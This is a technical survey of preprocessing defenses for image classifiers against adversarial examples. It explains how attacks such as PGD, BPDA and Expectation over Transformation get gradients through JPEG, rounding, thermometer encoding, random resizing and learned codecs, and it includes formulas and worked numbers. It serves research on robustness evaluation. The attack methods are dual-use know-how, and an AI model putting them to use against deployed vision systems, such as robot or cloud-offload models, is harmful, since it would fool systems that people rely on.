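# Input transformation and preprocessing defenses against adversarial images

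## How preprocessing defenses work and how attackers get gradients through them

A preprocessing defense protects an image classifier from adversarial examples by transforming every image before the classifier receives it. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly, within a set limit, so that the classifier mislabels it. The alteration is usually too faint for a person to notice. The transformation, which is meant to remove the alteration, can be as simple as compressing the image or rounding its colors, or it can be a neural network that redraws the whole image. Most of the early defenses of this kind failed once attackers took them into account, mainly because of two attack techniques published in 2017 and 2018.

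### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much an attacker may alter the image. It is usually the largest change allowed to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm). With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a common budget is 8/255, or about 0.031, which is eight steps on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image file.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such small changes can matter. The model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker raises every pixel value with a positive weight by ε and lowers every one with a negative weight by ε, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of values in the image and $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has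 about 150,000 values, so at ε = 8/255 the sum grows by about $4{,}700\,m$. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the sum by only about $12\,m$ if the weights are all of similar size, because most of it would cancel out. The attacker's perturbation can also look like noise to a person, but it has a much larger effect because its signs match those of the weights. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for small changes to add up in the same way. With ε = 0.007, they changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, gave to a photograph.

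To find the right signs for a deep network, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss. The loss $L$ is a number that is high when the classifier gives the correct label $y$ a low probability, and its gradient shows, for each pixel, whether raising that pixel would push the loss up or down. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write essentially as

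$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\big).$$

Each PGD step moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then clips any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

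PGD therefore became the usual way to measure robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly under attack. Any attack gives only an upper bound on this number, since a better attack might exist. The bound is not very informative if the gradient PGD uses is useless.

### The defended system

A preprocessing defense puts a function $g$ in front of a trained classifier $f$, so the whole system computes $f(g(x))$. It was reasonable to expect this to help, because adversarial perturbations are small and look like noise, and many image processing tools can remove small noise while keeping objects recognizable. The classifier also needs no retraining, whereas the main alternative, adversarial training, trains the classifier on adversarial examples, which takes considerable compute.

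Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) argued in *Feature Squeezing* that image formats store far more shades than anyone needs to recognize an object, which gives attackers more ways to alter an image. Reducing the number of shades should leave them fewer.

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) also wanted $g$ to be complex, non-differentiable and perhaps random, ideally so that even an attacker who knew both $g$ and the classifier would struggle. These properties make adversarial perturbations harder to compute but don't necessarily counteract them, so a function that only blocks gradients can leave the model vulnerable to all the same adversarial examples.

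### What the attacker knows

Whether a defense works depends heavily on what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguished three levels of knowledge, and later papers mostly use some version of them. An oblivious attacker may know the classifier but does not know that a defense is in place. A white-box attacker knows everything about the classifier and the defense except any random values the defense draws at test time. A black-box attacker lacks the model's parameters but may well know what kind of defense it uses. This attacker can train a substitute model and attack that instead, because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another.

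Names for types of attacker vary between papers. Guo and colleagues' "gray-box" attacker knows the classifier's parameters but is unaware of the defense, so it is oblivious as the term is used here.

An oblivious test runs PGD on $f$ alone and then passes the resulting images through $g$. If accuracy recovers, this shows only that perturbations tuned for $f$ do not carry over to the slightly different function $f(g(x))$, which may still have adversarial examples of its own.

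Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, argued that security against oblivious attackers, who are unaware of the defense, is too weak a claim to be useful. Carlini and Wagner had defined this extremely weak attacker only to show that some defenses failed even against it, and many published defenses already withstood it. In practice, any serious attacker would consider that a defense might be present and try to get around it, and even the black-box setting allows the attacker to know that one might be present.

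A defense meant as a security measure should hold up against attackers who know about it. Stopping oblivious attacks has some value, since it blocks images made for the bare classifier and then reused, but the protection lasts only until the attacker guesses that the preprocessing step $g$ exists. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defenses, therefore recommends a threat model in which the attacker knows how the defense works, and attacks that run through the full system.

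### Obfuscated gradients

Giving the attacker full knowledge does not settle the matter, because PGD can still fail for the wrong reason. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) describes how easily a designer can produce a model without useful gradients, by removing them, shrinking them or adding noise, and then mistake the failure of gradient attacks for robustness. Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reached similar conclusions at about the same time. They used the term obfuscated gradients for cases where the masking follows from the design of the defense, and found three forms of it:

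- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because $g$ contains a step that is not differentiable. JPEG compression and thermometer encoding (which turns each pixel value into a string of bits) both have this effect.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defense is random, as when it resizes each image by a random amount. The gradient from a single run describes a system that will be slightly different next time.
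- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when $g$ runs a neural network many times over. Backpropagation through such a long computation can shrink the gradient to nothing or blow it up. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, which use generative models to rebuild the image, are of this type.

Gradient shattering can also happen by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) trained classifiers on voting data and found that some became so confident that they output exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the other. Floating-point arithmetic then produced gradients of zero. A modified loss function got around the problem.

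A white-box attacker has every option that a weaker attacker has, and a larger budget includes every smaller one. Any result that contradicts this ordering suggests that the attack is failing for lack of a good gradient. Athalye and colleagues listed five such warning signs:

- A single gradient step does better than many small ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks. Against thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training, for example, images transferred from another model cut accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack left it at 80%.
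- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images. With unlimited changes the attacker could replace the picture outright, so success should reach 100%.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not bring more success. One of the ballot classifiers showed a version of this, with attack results that did not change steadily as ε grew.

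The authors cautioned that these signs may not catch every case. A defense that shows none of them could still be masking its gradients.

They then checked how common the problem was, taking the defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. They left out those with mathematical guarantees and one that claimed only black-box security, which left nine with claims of white-box robustness. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely, bringing accuracy down to between 0% and 9%, and broke the seventh, Defense-GAN, in part, leaving it at 55%. The two defenses that held up to their claims were both forms of adversarial training. (Several of the seven papers also proposed adding adversarial training; these figures are for the defense alone.)

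Five of the seven altered the input before classification. One of the others randomly switched off neurons inside the network, and the last was a detection method not intended as a defense.

### Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation

The attack on shattered gradients is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. By the chain rule, the gradient that PGD needs is

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)^\top \, \nabla_u L(f(u), y)\big|_{u=g(x)},$$

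where $J_g$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$. The second factor is an ordinary gradient of the classifier, and the attacker can compute it without trouble. The obstruction lies entirely in $J_g$, which for a step function is zero or undefined.

However, a useful preprocessor has to return roughly the image it received, or the classifier would fail on clean images too. So $g(x) \approx x$, and Athalye and colleagues replace the derivative of $g$ with that of the identity function, which is 1:

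$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) \approx \nabla_u L(f(u), y)\big|_{u=g(x)}.$$

The attacker runs the image through $g$, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and applies that gradient to the original image as if $g$ were the identity function. The straight-through estimator, which researchers already used to train networks with discrete parts, works the same way.

The approximation $g(x) \approx x$ does not strictly imply that $g$ has a derivative of 1. Two functions can have nearly equal values and completely different slopes, as a staircase and a ramp do. The identity's slope matches the overall slope of the staircase, which matters more than the local slope to an attacker who can move far enough to cross a stair.

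### BPDA on 3-bit rounding

Bit-depth reduction shows this with small numbers. Rounding to 3 bits leaves eight levels, spaced 1/7 (about 0.143) apart:

$$g(x) = \frac{\lfloor 7x + 0.5 \rfloor}{7}.$$

The seven boundaries lie midway between adjacent levels, at 0.071, 0.214, 0.357, 0.5 and so on. Everywhere else $g$ is flat, so its true derivative is zero and PGD does not change the image.

A pixel at 0.38 rounds to 0.429. If the classifier's loss would rise with a darker pixel, BPDA passes that gradient back through the rounding unchanged, and the attack darkens the original pixel. With a step size of 2/255, the pixel goes to 0.372, then 0.364, then 0.356. The rounded value stays at 0.429 for the first two steps, so the attack seems to have no effect. The third step crosses the rounding boundary at 0.357, and the rounded value drops to 0.286. The attacker has used 0.024 of a perturbation budget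 of 0.031, and the classifier's input has changed by 0.143.

The defense works as intended on a pixel at 0.43. The attacker's budget allows values only from 0.399 to 0.461, all of which still round to 0.429.

A perturbation can flip a pixel to another level if the pixel lies within ε of a boundary. The seven boundaries each have a band of width 2ε = 0.063, and together these bands cover about 44% of the range. If pixel values are spread evenly, about 44% of pixels can flip, and rounding erases any perturbation of the other 56%.

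Rounding erases some perturbations and enlarges others, so it doesn't reduce the average perturbation when pixel values are evenly spread. Suppose the attacker shifts every pixel upward by ε. The pixels within ε below a boundary, a fraction 7ε or 22% of the total, cross it, and each jumps by 1/7. The average change in the output is $7 \times \varepsilon \times \tfrac{1}{7} = \varepsilon$, the same as without rounding. This is also why a slope of 1 is a sensible substitute for the derivative of the rounding function.

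In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues attacked 3-bit rounding on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs in ten classes, before BPDA existed. They ran a gradient attack from many random starting points and checked after every step whether the rounded image also fooled the classifier. The attack succeeded on every image they tried. Rounding raised the average straight-line (ℓ2) distortion needed from 0.214 to 0.945, but the researchers judged the changes still imperceptible.

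Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, used BPDA to attack classifiers that round pixel values, with a budget of only 2/255. Rounding to eight levels raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 4.2% to 9.1% but cut accuracy on clean images from 95% to 84%. Retraining the classifier on rounded images raised robust accuracy to 28%. An adversarially trained classifier without rounding kept 45.5% against a budget four times as large.

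The one exception is MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where rounding to two levels raised robust accuracy from 0% to 75% at ε = 0.3. Nearly every pixel in MNIST is close to black or white, and a change of 0.3 cannot move such a pixel across the rounding threshold of 0.5. Chen and colleagues concluded that rounding helps when pixel values form well-separated clusters, which they do not in ordinary photographs.

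### BPDA in general

The identity approximation works only when the output of $g$ is close to its input and has the same format. Athalye and colleagues gave a general version for other cases. If a layer $f^i$ is not differentiable, the attacker finds a differentiable function $s$ with $s(x) \approx f^i(x)$, runs $f^i$ on the forward pass, and uses the derivative of $s$ on the backward pass.

The stand-in should replace the real layer only on the backward pass. In tests, using it in both directions made the attack many times weaker against one defense and useless against another, because an attack that runs the stand-in forward searches for images that fool the stand-in. When the real layer runs forward, the attacker computes each gradient at the point the defended system actually reaches. The gradients are still slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more iterations.

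The stand-in can take many forms. For rounding, Chen and colleagues used a weighted average of all the levels $c_1, \dots, c_k$, with the nearest levels counting most:

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_j c_j\, e^{-\beta |x - c_j|}}{\sum_j e^{-\beta |x - c_j|}}.$$

As β grows, this approaches true rounding, and at moderate β it has a usable slope everywhere. The attacker can also train a network to imitate $g$. *Keep It Real* (2025) trained a U-Net, a common image-to-image network, to imitate defenses based on learned compression. At a budget of 16/255, the imitation sometimes gave a stronger attack than the defense's true gradients, so BPDA can be worth trying even where $g$ is differentiable.

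Attackers can also avoid vanishing and exploding gradients by changing the variable they optimize. If $g$ maps images onto some restricted set, the attacker can search within that set by writing the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ is differentiable and $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. The preprocessor leaves these images unchanged, so the attacker needs gradients only through $f(h(z))$.

### Expectation over Transformation

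Attacking a random defense requires a different method. For each image, the defense draws a transformation $t$ from a distribution $T$. A white-box attacker knows $T$ but not which $t$ will be drawn, and a perturbation tuned to one draw may fail on the next. The attacker therefore optimizes the average loss over all draws, $\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}[L(f(t(x)), y)]$.

If there are finitely many transformations with probabilities $p_t$, this average is a weighted sum whose weights do not depend on $x$. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so

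$$\nabla_x \sum_t p_t\, L(f(t(x)), y) = \sum_t p_t\, \nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y).$$

The same exchange holds for continuous distributions under mild smoothness conditions. The right-hand side is itself an average, which the attacker can estimate by sampling:

$$\nabla_x \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}[L(f(t(x)), y)] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)), y).$$

Expectation over Transformation (EOT) estimates the gradient through a randomized defense by averaging gradients over several random draws. The attacker takes fresh draws at each step of PGD, so the noise in the estimates tends to average out over the attack. The number of draws can be modest, and Athalye and colleagues found that ten per step were enough against an ICLR defense that randomly switched off neurons.

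*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for a different problem, making physical objects that fool a classifier from any angle. It treated viewpoint, lighting and camera noise as the random transformation. The best-known result is a 3D-printed turtle that a standard classifier labeled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Random resizing by a few pixels does little to stop a perturbation that can survive being printed, turned around and photographed.

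When a defense is both random and non-differentiable, as image quilting is, the attacker combines BPDA with EOT by using BPDA inside each random draw. The combination still works on new systems. *GateDrain* (2026) studied devices that answer with a small local model when it is confident and otherwise send the image to a larger model in the cloud. The attacker tries to force the expensive cloud call rather than cause a wrong label. Preprocessing seemed to protect against an attacker who was unaware of it. Under BPDA and EOT with ε = 8/255, all twelve preprocessing settings failed, and the devices sent at least 99.8% of the 1,000 test images to the cloud.

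An evaluation can use BPDA and EOT and still be unsound. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen later defenses of various kinds. The defenses' designers had already tested almost all of them with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defense. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one.

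## Fixed transformations: JPEG, feature squeezing and thermometer encoding

A fixed transformation changes a given image the same way every time. An attacker who knows the transformation can therefore work out exactly what the classifier will receive, and needs only a usable gradient to craft an adversarial image. Researchers have still kept returning to fixed transformations, especially compression, because they take little compute and work well against attackers who don't know about the defense.

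### How JPEG removes a perturbation

JPEG first separates an image's brightness from its color and halves the resolution of the two color channels in each direction. It then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the 64 pixel values of a block as 64 coefficients. The first coefficient gives the block's average level, and the rest give the strength of wave patterns ranging from broad shading to fine checkerboards.

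Most of the loss comes from the next step, quantization. JPEG divides each coefficient $C_{ij}$ by a step size $Q_{ij}$ and rounds to the nearest whole number:

$$D_{ij} = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{C_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}\right).$$

The decoder multiplies $D_{ij}$ by $Q_{ij}$, so any detail smaller than about half a step disappears. Fine patterns get larger steps because people barely notice them. Shin and Song list the standard step sizes in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*. For brightness at quality 50, the step is 16 for the block average and 99 for the finest pattern. The steps double at quality 25 and halve at quality 75.

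If an attacker changes the brightness of every pixel in a block by 8 levels out of 255, up or down at random, the change spreads over all 64 coefficients and typically shifts each by about 8. Most photographs contain little of the finest pattern, so rounding removes a shift of 8 in its coefficient, which is far below half the step of 99. If the attacker instead raises all 64 pixels by 8, the first coefficient rises by 64 and the others don't change. Since 64 is exactly four steps of 16, the change survives rounding intact. JPEG is therefore good at removing fine-grained perturbations, but an attacker can use coarser ones instead.

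### Early results with JPEG

Image datasets consist almost entirely of JPEG files. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, reasoned that a perturbation would probably push an image outside the set of images that JPEG can produce, and that compressing it again might bring it back. They tested this on ImageNet, a large dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step of size ε. The classifier was right on 58% of clean images. At ε = 1/255 the attack cut this to 23%, and compression at quality 75 raised it to 48%. Compression helped less against larger perturbations, raising accuracy only from 9% to 17% at ε = 10/255.

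To test whether any noise of the same size would work as well, Dziugaite and colleagues took the pixel changes that JPEG had made to each image attacked at 1/255, shuffled their positions and added them to the attacked image. Accuracy fell to 7%, so JPEG's benefit depends on where it changes the pixels. They still judged JPEG compression "far from a solution."

Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017), in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, reported much better recovery. They retrained a classifier on compressed images, which they called vaccination, once at each of nine quality levels from 100 down to 20. Each of the nine models then voted on the image at each of the nine qualities, giving 81 votes. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble raised accuracy from 29% to 80% under FGSM and from 27% to 83% under the DeepFool attack, the latter the same as on clean images.

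The DeepFool result is less impressive than it looks because DeepFool searches for the smallest change that crosses the classifier's decision boundary. Its images end up just past the boundary, where almost any disturbance can push them back. Das and colleagues found that even JPEG quality 100, which changes the coefficients very little, stopped much of the attack.

All of these attacks targeted the original classifier. Das and colleagues suggested that if an attacker learned about the ensemble, the defender could switch to a different combination of JPEG quality levels.

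*SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) compresses each 8 by 8 block of the image at a JPEG quality chosen at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80. Four models, each retrained at one of those qualities, then vote on the label. On ImageNet, this lowered clean accuracy from 75.6% to 72.1%. Under an iterated version of FGSM with ε = 4/255, it raised accuracy from 7.5% to 65.6%, compared with 62.4% for plain JPEG at quality 20. An ordinary desktop computer compressed 50,000 images in less than two minutes.

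However, the attacks in these tests again targeted the original classifier, without the compression or the retrained models. The SHIELD paper discusses BPDA and Shin and Song's attack on JPEG but tests neither. It questions whether Shin and Song's attack would work against random block qualities. An attacker who knows the scheme can apply EOT to these random qualities.

### Attacks through JPEG

Rounding is the only step of JPEG that blocks gradients. Shin and Song replaced it with

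$$\mathrm{round}(x) + (x - \mathrm{round}(x))^3.$$

This approximation differs from true rounding by at most 0.125, and its slope is zero only at whole numbers. With this one substitution, an attacker can run ordinary gradient attacks through the compression and the classifier together.

Shin and Song tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50, a standard classifier. The attack had to produce one particular wrong label out of 1,000, with a budget of 7/255. Its success rates depended on which version of the system the attacker used to compute the perturbation:

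| Attack computed for | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 99.2% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Classifier with JPEG at quality 25 | 1.3% | 3.3% | 14.2% | 64.5% |
| All four settings together | 97.2% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

The first row shows why JPEG looked so promising. The second suggests that a defender could benefit from keeping the quality setting secret, since a perturbation tuned to quality 25 works poorly at other settings. But an attacker who optimizes for several settings at once loses almost no effectiveness, and even does slightly better at quality 25. Switching qualities, as Das and colleagues planned, would therefore offer little protection unless the new settings were far from any the attacker had tried.

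Athalye and colleagues found that attackers don't need a differentiable JPEG. They broke the defense using BPDA, with the identity function replacing JPEG in the backward pass. They gave no separate accuracy figure for JPEG. *Keep It Real* (2025) later measured several attacks on a JPEG-protected ResNet-50 at 8/255 on ImageNet. Accuracy was 70.3% on clean images and 60.8% under an oblivious attack. Ten steps of BPDA with the identity reduced it to 10.0%, and ten steps through a differentiable JPEG reduced it to 5.2%. With 400 steps, on a sample of 5,000 images, it fell to 0.02%.

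Compressing the image repeatedly does not help either, because the extra rounds only mask the gradient, which can make the defense look stronger than it is. With 50 rounds of JPEG, an attack that computed gradients through all 50 rounds left accuracy at 67.9%, while an attack that computed them through a single round reduced it to 7.1%.

Compression may also reduce a classifier's margin, which is the correct class's lead over the runner-up. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) added perturbations after compression instead of before it. On the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, FGSM cut accuracy to 8.5% on compressed images and 23.4% on ordinary ones at similar visible distortion. They attribute the difference to smaller margins. Because the attacker bypasses the compression step, the result does not measure JPEG as a defense.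 Retraining the classifiers on compressed images, which the study did not do, might also have restored some of the margin.

### Feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues used simple transformations mainly to detect attacks. Their method, feature squeezing, runs the classifier twice, once on the original image and once on a "squeezed" copy with fewer shades or some smoothing. If $p(x)$ is the list of probabilities that the classifier assigns to the classes, the detector flags the image when

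$$\lVert p(x) - p(g(x)) \rVert_1 > T.$$

The left side adds up the differences between the two lists, and the defender sets the threshold $T$ high enough that few clean images exceed it. The idea is that squeezing should hardly change the prediction for an ordinary photograph but will often stop a fragile adversarial perturbation from working, so that the difference exceeds $T$.

This kind of detector flags images that fool the classifier only when they are not squeezed, so an attacker has to find an image that the classifier gets wrong in the same way with and without squeezing. He et al. (2017) found such images with an adaptive attack and defeated the detector using small perturbations.

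Shin and Song's results make this less surprising. Of their images optimized for all four settings, 97.2% received the attacker's chosen label without compression and 90.5% received it at quality 75. So at least 87% received the same wrong label with and without compression, although the attack did not try to evade a detector. Feature squeezing compares the predicted probabilities for all classes, so matching labels would not always evade detection, but an attack can also minimize the difference between the two sets of probabilities.

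### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding started from a theory about why adversarial examples exist. If networks are vulnerable because they respond almost linearly to each pixel, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued, then a different way of representing pixels might break the linearity. The encoding replaces each pixel value $x$ with $l$ bits, where

$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

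With ten levels, a value of 0.66 exceeds the first six thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.6, so $\tau(0.66) = 1111110000$. The network has a separate weight for each bit, so its response to brightness can jump up or down at each threshold instead of following a straight line. As with rounding, changing a pixel's value has no effect unless the change crosses a threshold.

Ordinary gradient descent does not work on the bits, so the designers wrote their own attack, logit-space projected gradient ascent. Under this attack, with ε = 0.031 on CIFAR-10, thermometer encoding kept 50% accuracy. Adding adversarial training on examples generated by the attack raised accuracy to 80%. That would have been a remarkable result, since adversarial training alone keeps about 47%.

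Athalye and colleagues attacked the encoding with BPDA. The encoding maps each number to ten, so the identity function cannot stand in for it on the backward pass. They replaced each bit with a ramp, $\min(\max(x - k/l, 0), 1)$, which is flat below the threshold and has a slope of 1 above it. Accuracy fell from 50% to 0%, or to 1% with half the perturbation budget.

The adversarially trained version fell from 80% to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves by itself, so the encoding had apparently made the model less robust. Adversarial training prepares a model for the kind of examples it sees in training, and the examples used here came from an attack that was too weak.

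### Learned codecs

Some researchers responded to JPEG's failure by designing compression specifically for defense. Feature distillation keeps JPEG's structure but sets the quantization steps to suit a classifier instead of the human eye. ComDefend replaces JPEG with two neural networks, one to compress the image and one to reconstruct it.

*Keep It Real* tested a newer generation of learned codecs, which other researchers had developed for ordinary image compression. Some aim only for low distortion, meaning that the output should be close to the original pixel by pixel. Others also aim for realism, meaning that the output should look like a natural photograph. A realistic codec may discard the exact texture of a tree's leaves and fill in a plausible texture of its own. Two of the codecs, CRDR and MRIC, have an adjustable realism setting, which allowed a direct comparison. At 8/255 on ImageNet,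 with a ResNet-50, accuracy was as follows:

| Codec | Clean images | Oblivious attack | Strongest attack in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 60.8% | 0.24% |
| Hyperprior (low realism) | 78.7% | 27.2% | 0.02% |
| HiFiC (high realism) | 61.5% | 56.8% | 6.7% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 44.1% | 8.6% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 57.4% | 21.2% |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.8% | 49.4% | 12.2% |
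| MRIC, high realism | 63.1% | 57.4% | 21.1% |

Realism helped in every pair. The researchers suggest that realistic output avoids the artifacts that confuse classifiers and that the invented detail hides the perturbation.

The researchers made a serious effort to rule out gradient masking, which Hyperprior illustrates. When they computed gradients through this codec, accuracy stayed near 79% at almost every budget, but the gradients were effectively noise, since replacing them with random numbers made little difference. When they instead trained a network to imitate the codec and used its gradients for BPDA, accuracy fell to 0.02%.

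By contrast, the accuracy of high-realism CRDR falls steadily as the perturbation budget grows, down to 1.3% at 16/255 in the longest attack. At 8/255, attacking with the codec's true gradients leaves 23.9% accuracy, while attacking with the imitation network's gradients leaves 26.6%. If the codec's robustness came mainly from obscured gradients, the imitation network should have produced the stronger attack.

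The researchers also measured how much the loss varies as the image changes slightly, since a jagged loss misleads gradient attacks. Its standard deviation was 0.33 for CRDR at low realism and 0.32 at high realism, so realism does not seem to add any gradient masking. But it was 0.05 for the classifier alone. Masking therefore does not explain the difference between the two settings, but these figures do not show how much it contributes to the results in both.

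There are signs that gradient masking contributes to CRDR's apparent robustness. At 16/255, an attack using the imitation network leaves 8% accuracy, while one using CRDR's true gradients leaves 14%. Gradients from a lower realism setting also give a slightly stronger attack on the high-realism codec than its own gradients do. The researchers concluded from a further test, with repeated compression, that CRDR still masks its gradients to some extent.

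A more basic problem is that most of the attacks in the table took only ten steps. In a separate test on 5,000 images, high-realism CRDR kept 24.4% accuracy after ten steps, 10.9% after 50 and 6.5% after 400. Accuracy was still falling slowly between 200 and 400 steps. High realism still helped, as the low-realism version had fallen to 1.5%, but the headline figure of 21% greatly overestimates robust accuracy. An attack that handled the jagged loss better, or targeted the details the codec preserves, might lower accuracy further.

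The eleven leading classifiers on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, kept 39% to 51% accuracy at the same budget with no codec. They are larger and newer than the ResNet-50, so the gap is not entirely due to the method of defense. Adding CRDR to them is a fairer test, and it lowered each one's accuracy by five to eight points.

### Patches

A patch attack changes only a small region of the image but can change those pixels by any amount. The patch is plainly visible, like a sticker on a road sign, and an attacker can print it and place it in the real world. To defend against patches, a preprocessor needs to find and suppress that region instead of cleaning faint noise from the whole image.

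Local gradient smoothing targets adversarial patches, which tend to contain many abrupt changes between neighboring pixels. It measures these changes block by block and darkens the areas where they are strongest. Chiang and colleagues broke the defense in 2020 by including the smoothing step when they optimized the patch.

Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, also tested JPEG against patches, on models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models refine random noise into a movement over ten steps, and the attack optimizes a patch to disrupt the first step. In simulation, a patch covering about 2% of the wrist camera's image made one such model, π0, fail at nearly every task it could otherwise complete.

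JPEG compression at quality 50 cut the attack's success rate to 2%, which is surprising because the attack could change pixels inside the patch without limit. But the attack seems to work only above a certain strength. When Tae and Lee limited the pixel changes, it succeeded less than 9% of the time at limits up to 0.05 and 97% of the time at 0.1. Compression may weaken the patch just enough to take it below such a threshold. On a set of longer tasks, however, the patch still succeeded 16% to 21% of the time even at quality 10, the strongest compression they tried.

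Tae and Lee then included JPEG in the patch's optimization, and its success rate at quality 50 rose from 2% to 28.7%. They see compression as a simple way to reduce the risk, which is fair on these numbers because the patch almost always succeeds without it. But they report this adaptive attack at only one quality setting, and an attacker could achieve at least 28.7%. On ImageNet, JPEG also preserved some accuracy against short adaptive attacks but almost none against longer ones.

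## Randomized transformations: resizing, quilting, pixel deflection and random ensembles

Some designers made the transformation random, hoping that a perturbation tuned to one version of an image would fail on the next.

### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, start with an image 299 pixels on a side, resize it to a random side $r$ from 299 to 330, and place it at a random position in a 331-pixel square, filling the rest with zeros. An image of side $r$ fits in $(332-r)^2$ positions, so the number of possible patterns is

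$$\sum_{r=299}^{330} (332-r)^2 = 12{,}528.$$

The classifier needs no retraining. On images that it classified correctly before, four ImageNet classifiers kept 97% to 99% accuracy.

Random resizing and padding worked well against attackers who were unaware of it. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack, which both look for a small perturbation that just fools the classifier, each cut the accuracy of Inception-v3, a standard classifier, to 0%. The defense restored it to 98% and 97%, respectively. Combined with an adversarially trained classifier, the defense also came second out of 107 entries in a 2017 competition. It scored 0.924, compared with 0.773 for that kind of classifier alone.

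For attackers who know about the defense, Xie and colleagues accepted that the strongest attack would take all 12,528 patterns into account, but called this "computationally impossible." They attacked 21 fixed patterns instead, made from five sizes and up to five positions for each. They then tested the resulting images on those 21 patterns and on fresh random ones. For Inception-v3, accuracy was as follows:

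| Attack | The 21 fixed patterns | Fresh random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 10/255 | 30.4% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0.6% | 81.3% |
| C&W | 0.6% | 62.9% |

The C&W attack overfitted: it fooled the classifier on nearly all of the patterns it had optimized for, but most of its images failed on new ones. FGSM's perturbations carry over to new patterns almost perfectly, but it is a weak attack because it takes only a single step. FGSM reduced the classifier's accuracy to 32.8%, the lowest under any attack tested, but none of those attacks was both strong and general.

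Athalye and colleagues' EOT attack drew 30 new patterns at each of 1,000 steps, so it could not overfit to a fixed set. A small sample estimates the average gradient well enough because the patterns differ by only about 10% in size and a few dozen pixels in position. Accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0% at ε = 0.031, even though an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs.

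### Total variation minimization and image quilting

Guo and colleagues compared five transformations on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier. Three were simple: random cropping and rescaling, rounding pixel values to 3 bits, and JPEG compression at quality 75. The other two, which the researchers expected to be hardest to attack, rebuild the image.

Total variation minimization discards a random half of the pixel values and looks for the simplest image that agrees with the rest. Let $X$ be a random mask with 1 for each value it keeps and 0 for each value it drops. The defense replaces the image $x$ with the $z$ that solves

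$$\min_z \; \lVert X \odot (z - x) \rVert_2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{TV}(z),$$

where ⊙ multiplies element by element, λ is 0.03, and

$$\mathrm{TV}(z) = \sum_k \Big[ \sum_i \lVert z_{i,:,k} - z_{i-1,:,k} \rVert_2 + \sum_j \lVert z_{:,j,k} - z_{:,j-1,k} \rVert_2 \Big].$$

The first term penalizes departures from the pixels that the mask kept. The second, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighboring rows and neighboring columns in each color channel $k$. Faint noise over a patch of sky adds to the total variation, and removing it barely increases the first term, so the solution smooths it away. The outline of a bird does too, but removing it would increase the first term much more.

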